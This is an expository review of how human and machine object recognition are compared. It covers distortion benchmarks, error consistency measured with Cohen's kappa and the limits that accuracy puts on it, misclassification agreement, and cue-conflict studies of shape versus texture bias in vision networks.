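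Everyone who worked on a set saw the same images, so researchers can compare errors image by image. This design also limits the number of images. A typical distortion has 1,280 images, with 160 at each of eight levels. An accuracy of 50% measured on 160 images has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a small gap between two curves at one level is weak evidence of a real difference.

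### Few observers in a laboratory

Each of the twelve distortions from 2018 had four observers, and the other sets had between five and ten. An online study could have recruited hundreds, but Geirhos and colleagues chose a small-N design, the usual approach in psychophysics, in which a few people each complete many trials under tight control. In the laboratory, they could time each picture to the millisecond, fix the viewing distance and check everyone's eyesight beforehand. An online participant might be distracted or have a dim screen, and screen quality matters a great deal when the experiment uses low-contrast pictures.

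The design gives a precise curve for each observer but a poor estimate of how much people vary. A reanalysis in *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) found that the ten observers' accuracy on 80 of the benchmark's silhouettes ranged from 59% to 84%. With differences that large, an average over four people depends noticeably on which four took part. The laboratory data are therefore good evidence for a large difference between people and machines like those of 2018, but weak evidence that a network has passed people in general by two or three points.

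### What made networks more accurate

The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture. A network called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, averaged 82.9% across all 17 sets, well above the human average. A standard ResNet-50, trained on about 1.2 million images from ImageNet, averaged 55.9%.

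The amount of training data had the largest effect. A ResNet-50 trained on 14 million images scored 65.4%, and one trained on 940 million scored 67.7%. In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, a larger training set was also associated with higher accuracy, while the type of network had no clear effect on its own. The models trained on more data also differed in their training methods, so this analysis cannot fully isolate the effect of the number of images. More data did not always lead to high accuracy. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, was among the three most accurate models, but a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did very badly.

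One of the team's controls shows how to test such an explanation. Self-supervised networks learn from photographs without labels, which some researchers consider closer to how people learn. Five of the eight in the benchmark did no better than ordinary networks, but the other three, all versions of a method called SimCLR, did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and edge-filtered images. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, blurring or changing the colours, and trains the network to match them.

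Either the lack of labels or the altered copies might explain the improvement. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compared SimCLR with networks that had trained on the same alterations but learned from labels. These networks coped with the distortions just as well, so the alterations explain the improvement. Without this comparison, SimCLR's curves would have looked like evidence that learning without labels helps networks cope with distortions.

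The team used a similar test to check whether better labels explained CLIP's success, since some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. It was no more robust than a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels.

Robustness to one kind of change also did not guarantee robustness to another. Of five networks given different amounts of training against adversarial images, the one with the most scored 50.1% on the benchmark, while the one with no such training scored 54.5%.

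### Distortions for models trained on the web

A training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes blurred, faded and grainy ones. Geirhos and colleagues already suspected this of CLIP's training data. If they were right, CLIP's good results on such images may come from training on similar ones, as with the networks trained on one kind of noise in 2018.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, looked into this with ImageNet-C, a widely used set of distorted photographs, and LAION, a huge public collection of web images. They easily found LAION images with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression as ImageNet-C. They then designed six stranger distortions:

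- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture in short strokes.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of it sideways and separates the colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

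Models were much less accurate on these images than on those of ImageNet-C. This could be because the distortions were unfamiliar or because they destroyed the objects, so the team trained one model on the new distortions. Its accuracy rose to between 67% and 98%, depending on the distortion, so the images still held enough information to recognise most of the objects. The team also compared the statistics of the image collections and found that LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was. These checks make it likely that the new distortions were unfamiliar, though nobody can search all of a commercial model's training data.

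Nineteen people classified the images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one and then 2 seconds to answer. The table compares them with EVA-G, the most accurate model overall.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
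| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best scores of different people. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, also above the average person.

Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming people. The overall figures support that, but nearly all of EVA-G's lead over the average person comes from the last three distortions, where it averaged 77% and people averaged 39%. On the first three, EVA-G averaged 58% and people 55%, and the best person beat the model on each distortion. A benchmark with more mosaics and fewer stickers would have given people and the model similar scores.

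The model may also do well on images with stickers without relying much on the object itself. The stickers cover about two thirds of the object at the mildest level and about nine tenths at the strongest. Li and colleagues think that some models then rely on the visible background. This is plausible but untested, since they did not show the objects without their backgrounds.

### Viewing time and unusual poses

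Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used pictures without backgrounds in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered computer models of 51 objects, such as a stretcher and a violin, both upright and rotated to odd angles in three dimensions. Observers chose between two names for each object. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150, followed by a mask. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit.

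| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Testing people only at 40 milliseconds would have suggested that the vision networks were as good as people, but with no time limit, people were more than 30 points ahead on the same pictures. Ollikka and colleagues therefore question the conclusion drawn from the 2021 benchmark, which gave people at most 200 milliseconds. They also point out that most of its distortions affect local detail, while an unusual pose changes the object's whole outline. The benchmark's only rotations were of the flat picture, and the best networks beat people on those.

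The selection of pictures favoured people somewhat. The researchers chose the poses using another network, EfficientNet, and nearly half of the unusual ones were poses it had got wrong. On the poses EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80%, still far below people with unlimited time. In the unlimited condition, people had also seen the pictures before, and the two names were on the screen from the start. The improvement from 40 to 150 milliseconds is cleaner evidence, because only the exposure time changed.

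It is unclear what people do with the extra time, but they may gather more detail, use feedback within the brain or move their eyes across the object. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a finding from 1985 that the time people need to recognise an object grows in proportion to its angle from upright. A feed-forward network takes the same time for every image. According to the paper, training on more poses is not an easy fix, because it would take a very large number of pictures of objects at odd angles.

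Gemini's score of 97.7% shows that machines could already recognise the objects in these pictures in 2024. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have fitted the two names to the picture, as people can, or may simply have learned from different data. Google has not published enough about Gemini's training to decide between these explanations.

### Models tested in 2026

Silhouettes were among the five sets on which people still outperformed models in 2021. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 of them. Of these models, 34 beat the 71.9% scored by the original ten observers.

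The test conditions partly explain that lead. Fifteen of the models cannot answer in words, so the researchers gave each a readout, a small classifier fitted to the frozen model's internal features. They fitted it on the other half of the silhouettes, so these systems had some training on silhouettes before the test. The general-purpose models had no such help, but the images have been public for years and may be in their training data. The human scores come from the original experiment, in which people saw each image only briefly.

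People remain far ahead of models on some other images. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether an observer can join scattered local cues into a whole. On the same 60 items and questions, two people scored 66.7% on average, while GPT-5.5 scored 18.3% and two other recent models scored 28.3% and 30.0%. Two people are a very small sample, but the human average was almost the same across the full set of 120 items, at 66.4%. On one family of items, though, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%. Observers had to name the object themselves, which is harder than picking from the 16 names offered for the silhouettes.

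### What an accuracy curve measures

An accuracy curve is most useful for comparing observers on the same images at the same level of distortion. It shows how much distortion each observer can tolerate before accuracy falls, and whether a change in training alters that amount. Comparing different distortions is harder, because there is no natural way to equate an amount of blur with a loss of contrast. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the images of the 2021 benchmark by how difficult people find them.

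A single score for the whole curve also depends on which distortion levels are included. The 2021 benchmark leaves out the easiest level of each distortion, where the picture is intact, and every level at which people average below 20%. For one of the scrambling distortions, this leaves only three of eight levels. The rule makes sense for comparing errors, because errors made by guessing are not evidence of how people see. But it also excludes levels where a network might still recognise objects that people cannot, so it probably makes the machines look slightly worse on accuracy.

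A curve, like a single score, does not show which parts of a picture an observer relied on or which images the observer got wrong. In 2021, people and models still differed widely in their errors, even where their accuracies matched.

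## Comparing errors item by item

Two observers who are each right on 90% of images must agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never fail on the same image. A count of agreements therefore mostly reflects how accurate the observers are. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement expected by chance. It is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers. Kappa dates from 1960, and social scientists use it to check how well two people agree when they sort the same material.

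### The formula

Both observers respond to the same images, and the researchers mark each response as right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong. The expected agreement is the share on which two unrelated observers with the same accuracies would agree. If the accuracies are *p* and *q*:

expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

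Suppose a person and a program classify the same 400 images, with these results:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 250 | 50 |
| Person wrong | 50 | 50 |

Each is right on 300 of the 400 images (75%), and they agree on 300 (also 75%). By chance they would agree on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 of the images. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33, so their agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect.

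A kappa of 1 means the two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance. A negative value means they tend to fail on different images. In the earlier example with ten photographs, program A has a kappa of 1 with the person, and program B has −0.25.

In 1964, before the measure existed, the psychologist David Green argued that psychophysics should predict how people respond to individual stimuli, an approach he called "molecular psychophysics". He also expected accuracy to become a poor way of judging models of perception once the models were good enough.

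Geirhos and his co-authors regard similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy, since two systems can reach the same answers by different steps. The claim that similar errors are necessary also needs qualifying, because people sometimes make errors by accident, such as clicking on the wrong icon, and two people with identical vision would make those slips on different images. Researchers therefore need the kappa between pairs of people as a reference for human reliability.

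### How accuracy limits kappa

Kappa corrects for accuracy but still depends on it. Suppose a program is right on 95 of 100 images and a person on 60. The program must be right on at least 35 images that the person gets wrong, so the two can agree on at most 65%. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59. Kappa is therefore at most (0.65 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.15.

This limit applies however similar the observers are. If a network scored 95% on clear images and an exact copy scored 60% on blurred versions, their kappa could not exceed 0.15 either. A kappa of 0.15 would be low for two observers of equal accuracy, but for this pair it means their errors overlap as much as possible.

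The limit becomes tighter as one observer approaches perfection. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa is 0 if one observer makes no errors and the other makes some. If neither makes any, kappa is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) applies this to benchmarks of distorted images, where a model's error consistency with people has to approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A test that is too easy for current models can therefore make them look less human as they improve.

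### The first results

In 2020, Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet. Ten observers had classified line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On the combined images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The networks agreed with one another far more than people did. The highest kappa for any pair of networks was 0.793, between two networks with different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

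Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did not make more human-like errors on the line drawings or the images with conflicting cues. AlexNet, from 2012, was as consistent with people as much newer networks were. On silhouettes, more accurate networks did make more human-like errors. The researchers concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

The accuracies in the study make part of that result less informative than it looks. They set the highest kappa that ResNet-50 could have reached with a typical observer, shown in the last column:

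| Images | People's accuracy | ResNet-50's accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | about 0.05 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 78% | 18% | about 0.12 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | about 0.55 |

On line drawings, the kappa had to be close to zero. On images with conflicting cues, ResNet-50 reached more than half of its highest possible kappa. Two networks that both score about 18% have no such limit, so some of the contrast between network pairs and human–network pairs comes from accuracy alone. The networks clearly differed from people on these images because they got most of them wrong, but that was already clear from the accuracies. Silhouettes allowed a much higher kappa, and they were also the images on which better networks came closer to people.

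One comparison in the study avoids this problem. CORnet-S is a network with feedback connections, designed to resemble the primate visual system. At the time, it led Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain and behaviour of primates. On the images with conflicting cues, CORnet-S and ResNet-50, an ordinary feed-forward network, were each right 18% of the time, so their kappas with people had the same upper limit. Kappa with people was 0.066 for CORnet-S and 0.068 for ResNet-50, while kappa between the two networks was 0.711. CORnet-S's errors were no more human-like than ResNet-50's, despite its feedback connections.

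### Accuracy caught up before errors did

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 52 models on the 2021 benchmark of distorted images, in which every observer of a set saw the same pictures. By then the best models were more accurate than people on most of the image sets. Their errors still differed from people's, and the most accurate model was among the least human-like.

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
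|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (300 million images) | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| CLIP (400 million images with text) | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 (940 million images) | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| ResNet-50 (14 million images) | 65.4% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 (1.2 million images) | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student shows why the correction for chance is needed. It agreed with people on 76.4% of images, more than any other model, but mostly because both were often right. After the correction, it ranked 45th out of 52, close to AlexNet. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered accuracy but raised kappa from 0.178 to 0.240.

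The overall averages combine two patterns. On the five sets where people were still more accurate, such as sketches and silhouettes, a model's accuracy predicted its kappa almost perfectly, and models trained on more data came closer to people on both measures. On the sketches, CLIP and some other models made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. On the other twelve sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, the more robust models had no higher kappa than the rest.

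The limit on kappa probably explains part of this split. While a model is less accurate than people, improving it narrows the gap in accuracy and raises the limit. Once the model is more accurate than people, further improvement widens the gap and lowers the limit.

But the limit that unequal accuracy puts on kappa is unlikely to explain the whole difference between people and models. CLIP's accuracy was closest to people's, typically differing by about 15 percentage points at a given level of distortion. Two observers with that gap, at accuracies of 75% and 60%, could still reach a kappa of 0.67, far above CLIP's 0.281.

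Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks agree so closely with one another because those trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design. If so, changing a network's training data should alter its errors more than changing its design. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered to look like paintings.

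| Test images | Different design, same training images | Same design, different training images |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The prediction held on all five sets, though barely on silhouettes. Training on repainted photographs also makes a network better at recognising them, so a mismatch in accuracy may explain some of the lowest values. The researchers also predicted that ResNet-50 would agree less with a network whose design prevents it from learning the same shortcuts. They tested this with BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches of an image. BagNet-9 agreed with ResNet-50 less than a more flexible network did, much less on silhouettes (0.14 against 0.68) and slightly less on images with conflicting cues (0.44 against 0.48).

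Later models came closer to people on the same benchmark. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported the most human-like errors up to that time from Imagen, a model trained to generate images from text, not to classify them. Imagen's errors still agreed with people's much less than people's errors agreed with each other.

On the six stranger distortions of LAION-C, Li and colleagues found kappas between 0.15 and 0.45, which they took as a sign that people and machines still behave quite differently. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how consistently people agree with each other. The experiment cannot be used to measure this because each participant saw different images, leaving only one human response per image.

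### Kappa as a share of copied answers

A kappa of 0.33 is hard to interpret intuitively, so Klein and colleagues imagine a second observer who sometimes copies the first. On a share *c* of the images, the second observer gives the same response as the first, right or wrong. On the rest, they respond independently, with the same accuracy as the first.

If *E* is the expected agreement, the two observers agree on all the copied images and on a share *E* of the others, so the observed agreement is *c* + (1 − *c*)*E*. Subtracting *E* leaves *c*(1 − *E*), and dividing by 1 − *E* gives *c*. When two observers are equally accurate, kappa is therefore the share of copied results. In the example with 400 images, the program behaves as if it had copied a third of the person's results and produced the rest independently. The copying is hypothetical and only describes how much two sets of answers have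 in common.

When a model and people differ in accuracy, kappa equals the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. Suppose people are right 75% of the time and two models each copy 30% of people's responses. A model that is right 85% of the time would have a kappa of 0.35, and one that is right 65% of the time would have a kappa of 0.26, even though both copy the same share.

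The factor disappears when the observer being copied is right half the time. Both models in the example would then have a kappa of 0.30. Klein and colleagues therefore strongly recommend choosing images that people get right half the time.

This makes kappa easier to interpret, but kappa still depends on accuracy. If people are wrong on half the images, about half of the responses a model copies from them will be errors. A model that is wrong on only 10% of the images can copy at most 20% of the responses, so its kappa cannot exceed 0.20. Kappa still correctly measures how much the model shares with people, but a very accurate model cannot share much.

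### How many trials the measure needs

Kappa depends heavily on a small number of errors, so it varies a good deal from one sample of images to another. Many studies, including those of Ollikka and colleagues and Li and colleagues, reported it without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate the margin by bootstrapping, which works as follows:

1. Start with the right and wrong responses of both observers to *N* images.
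2. Draw *N* images at random from this set. The same image may come up more than once.
3. Calculate kappa for the images drawn.
4. Repeat many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

They also used the copying model to simulate observers with a known kappa of 0.5. At 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide. An interval that wide around the 0.33 in the earlier example would run from about 0.23 to 0.43. According to Klein and colleagues, the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark is also roughly 0.2. The width of such intervals shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

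The estimates are worst when observers are almost always right or almost always wrong. With few trials, one observer will then make no errors, or only errors, in some random draws. Kappa is 0 in those draws, which pulls the estimate below kappa's true value.

Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the 2021 benchmark. The benchmark calculates kappa separately for each observer and each level of distortion, often on just 160 images, and averages the results. They repeated this calculation on each of 10,000 random draws. The main finding still held, as people were more consistent with one another than with any model. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

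The ranking of the models was fairly stable, however. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the one from each random draw was 0.88, which means that about 94% of all pairs of models kept their order. Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is also a rather strict test of whether they differ, because all the models saw the same images and an unusual draw may raise or lower many of their scores together. The benchmark can therefore separate models that are far apart in the ranking, but a small difference, such as that between the ResNet-50 trained on 14 million images (0.240) and the one trained on 940 million (0.211), is weak evidence that the two models really differ.

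Bootstrapping also deals only with chance variation. Two people usually have similar accuracies, while a person and a model often do not, and more trials would not remove the advantage this gives pairs of people. Leaving out the distortion levels where accuracies differ greatly is not a good solution, because those levels would vary by model and the final scores would no longer be comparable.

Brain-Score includes the 2021 error consistency data in its ranking, and Klein and colleagues estimated margins of error for its 30 models with the highest kappas. A version of CLIP was the best, but the margins below it were so wide that any other model in the top ten could have been second. These margins are less certain than those for the original benchmark because Brain-Score does not store each model's individual responses. The researchers had to simulate the responses and guess each model's accuracy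 from the range that its kappa allowed.

For future studies, they advise at least 1,000 trials per observer, a margin of error on every result, and images on which accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%. By the square-root rule, 1,000 trials would still leave an interval about 0.13 wide for a single pair of observers.

The advice to aim for 75% accuracy conflicts with the preference for equal numbers of right and wrong human responses, which would require 50%, and the paper does not resolve this. The 75% target follows the usual practice in psychophysics of choosing a level at which participants make enough errors to be informative but stay motivated. The advantage of 50% is that kappas for models of different accuracy then have the same meaning. The better choice probably depends on the study. A target of 75% works well for comparing people with one model that is about as accurate as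 they are, because the factor is then 1 in any case. To rank many models of different accuracy, researchers could choose harder images, or stay at 75% and divide each kappa by its factor.

### Which wrong answer an observer gives

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. Two programs that fail on the same pictures as people do have the same kappa, even if one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. A teacher learns something from seeing that two students failed the same questions, but learns more if they also chose the same wrong options, which suggests that they share a misunderstanding or misread the question in the same way.

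Xu and colleagues therefore propose misclassification agreement, a measure that uses only the images that both observers got wrong. It again uses Cohen's kappa, now applied to the labels they chose. In the example with 400 images, the person and the program were both wrong on 50. Suppose they chose the same wrong label on 20 of these, or 40%. If each spread its wrong answers evenly over the same ten labels, they would match by chance on 10%. Misclassification agreement is then (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33.

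Error consistency and misclassification agreement can differ widely. In 14 of the image sets from the 2021 benchmark, Xu and colleagues found pairs of observers with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images. They suggest that neither observer could recognise some of these images, so the two guessed differently. Other pairs had low error consistency but moderate or high misclassification agreement, usually when both observers were very accurate.

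Misclassification agreement discards most of the data. In the example, only 50 of the 400 trials are left to analyse, and two observers who are each right 95% of the time might share only a handful of errors. When images are so distorted that people guess, the measure also partly reflects their guessing habits. Neither measure is reliable on very easy or very hard images, and they are most useful together, on images of moderate difficulty.

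Xu and colleagues also checked whether systems that make similar errors have similar internal processing. They compared the internal features of pairs of networks directly and found that, within a given set of images, networks with similar errors tended to have similar features. This supports using errors as indirect evidence of how a system works. But all of these pairs were machines, and many had similar designs and training, so the result may not hold when a person is compared with a machine.

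### A common scale of difficulty

Both measures depend on how hard the images are, so results for different distortions are comparable only at similar levels of difficulty. Xu and colleagues (2026) built a scale for this that positions every distortion level by how much it impairs people's performance.

They first convert each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), because accuracies on undistorted images bunch up just below 100% and the logit spreads them out. They then calculate an effect size called Glass's delta:

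delta = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

On undistorted images, the mean logit was about 2.14 (roughly 90% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone scored 75% on a distortion, the logit would be 1.10 and delta would be (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. At 50%, the logit would be 0 and delta about −7.6. The formula uses only the spread on undistorted images so that every distortion is measured in the same unit.

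The researchers then used a statistical method that looks for clusters in the deltas, and found that four groups fitted best:

- **Reference:** images with little or no distortion.
- **Near-OOD:** images on which accuracy falls moderately.
- **Far-OOD:** images on which accuracy falls much further but people still do better than chance.
- **Extreme-OOD:** images that people can no longer recognise, on which they score no better than chance.

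In the group names, OOD refers to difficulty for humans, whereas the term normally refers to a difference from a model's training data. The far group is the least distinct of the four, perhaps because the benchmark includes few levels in that range. For most distortions, each delta comes from only four people, so levels near a boundary could easily belong to the next group.

Sorting images by difficulty seems to capture something about how people fail. People's errors on two distortion levels were more alike when the levels belonged to the same difficulty group than when they were two strengths of the same distortion. In the near group, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. As distortion grew stronger, their wrong answers diverged before the sets of images they failed on did. On images with very low contrast, for example, people agreed closely on which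 images were too hard but hardly at all on what those images showed.

Xu and colleagues used the near and far groups to compare 31 models of three kinds. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, apply the same small filters all over an image and combine the results layer by layer. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Vision–language models, such as CLIP, learn from images paired with text. For each model, the researchers averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the same average for pairs of people.

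The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about the outcome. According to the abstract, convolutional networks are closer to people than vision transformers are in the near group, and transformers are closer in the far group. The introduction has it the other way round. The results section supports the abstract:

| Group | Order of closeness to people |
|---|---|
| Near-OOD | Vision–language models and convolutional networks ahead of vision transformers |
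| Far-OOD | Vision–language models and vision transformers ahead of convolutional networks |

Both differences were statistically significant, with exceptions for individual distortions. In the near group, transformers had higher error consistency than convolutional networks on blurred images. In the far group, convolutional networks had almost no error consistency on blurred and noisy images but about as much as the other models on low-contrast images.

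The researchers think the reversal comes from the features each kind of network uses. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, which mild distortion leaves partly intact and strong distortion destroys. Transformers rely less on texture, so they may still be able to use the coarse shapes that remain.

Differences in accuracy may explain part of the reversal. Transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks, and sometimes more accurate than people, on the easier images, while convolutional networks failed on many of the harder ones. In both cases, the lower-ranked kind of network may also be the one whose accuracy is further from people's, and dividing by the human–human value does not correct for that. The groups also differ in more than design. The vision–language models had different training data, and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, which is a convolutional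 network trained on a larger set of images.

In these comparisons, no model came close to the consistency between people. But the 31 models did not include the large general-purpose models of 2026, which have come much closer on at least one kind of image. On the benchmark's silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi found error consistencies of 0.54 to 0.59 between people and the strongest of these models, higher than the average between two people. These values are still within the range of individual observers, and 80 silhouettes are far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend.

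As with the survey predictions, a model can exceed the human reference because its responses are less noisy. It may fail only on items that most people fail, while in any pair of people, both members also make errors of their own.

Highly accurate models did not always make human-like errors on the silhouettes either. SigLIP, a model trained on images with text, was more accurate than people, but its right and wrong answers correlated at only 0.53 with the share of people who got each image right. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correlation was 0.81.

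## Stimuli built to separate rival explanations

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, the fur and the colours all indicate a cat. One network might rely on the outline and another on the fur, and both would answer "cat". Accuracy does not distinguish the two networks, and comparing errors helps only with the photographs they get wrong.

Experimenters can separate rival explanations by making two cues conflict in one image, or by weakening a single cue and measuring how far accuracy falls.

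### Cue conflict

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. The first experiments removed texture by showing people and networks silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but they had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style of the pictures could explain the failure.

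The team therefore made images that look more like photographs but contain conflicting cues. They used style transfer, a method that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background. The textures came from 48 pictures, either of surfaces such as elephant skin or of many similar objects side by side, such as bottles. All four networks in the study classified every source picture correctly.

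The best-known example is a photograph of a tabby cat, altered to give the cat an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71% confidence. It labelled the altered one "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

The full set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories. The analysis excludes images in which the two categories match. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

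Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

An observer who names the shape 60 times, the texture 20 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 60/80, or 75%.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

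Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to choose the shape answered almost exactly as the original group had. Those told to ignore the shape and choose the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks' preference for texture came from their training data, because small patches of texture are often enough to classify ImageNet photographs. BagNet-9, which classifies images using patches of 9 by 9 pixels, includes the right category in its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet images. The team rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these images, BagNet-9 reached a top-five accuracy of 10% on them, while ResNet-50 reached 79%.

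Training on the repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The same network design can therefore learn to rely mainly on shape or on texture, depending on its training data. The retrained network was also more robust to almost every distortion the team tried, but not to blur.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion about texture. They point out that the texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of shape, such as the contours of chairs. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the image. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

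A network can prefer a cue without relying on it. It might choose texture when cues conflict because the texture is prominent, yet classify ordinary photographs well without texture. To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

The researchers took 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and they removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Each of 20 people saw only one version of any photograph and answered by clicking on a word instead of an icon.

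The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
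| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance fell most when the pieces were small. Each piece of the 6-by-6 grid was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture, so a network that relied only on texture should still have recognised the objects. This is good evidence against the idea that such networks recognise objects by texture alone.

The result is weaker evidence that local shape matters more to networks than texture does, because the two manipulations differed in strength. When Burgert and colleagues measured the effects on other photographs, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges. They acknowledge that such side effects may influence a network, and that some modern training methods resemble the manipulations.

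In the same table, the basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture, while people lost about a fiftieth. The older claim that this network depends on texture more than people do therefore still holds, though the network depends even more on the arrangement of small parts. Better training reduces both weaknesses, and CLIP's results are close to those of people.

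Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another problem with the original images. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures. On the cue-conflict images, agreement, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may have chosen the shape partly because they could not tell what the texture was, which could also explain why people told to choose the texture so often failed.

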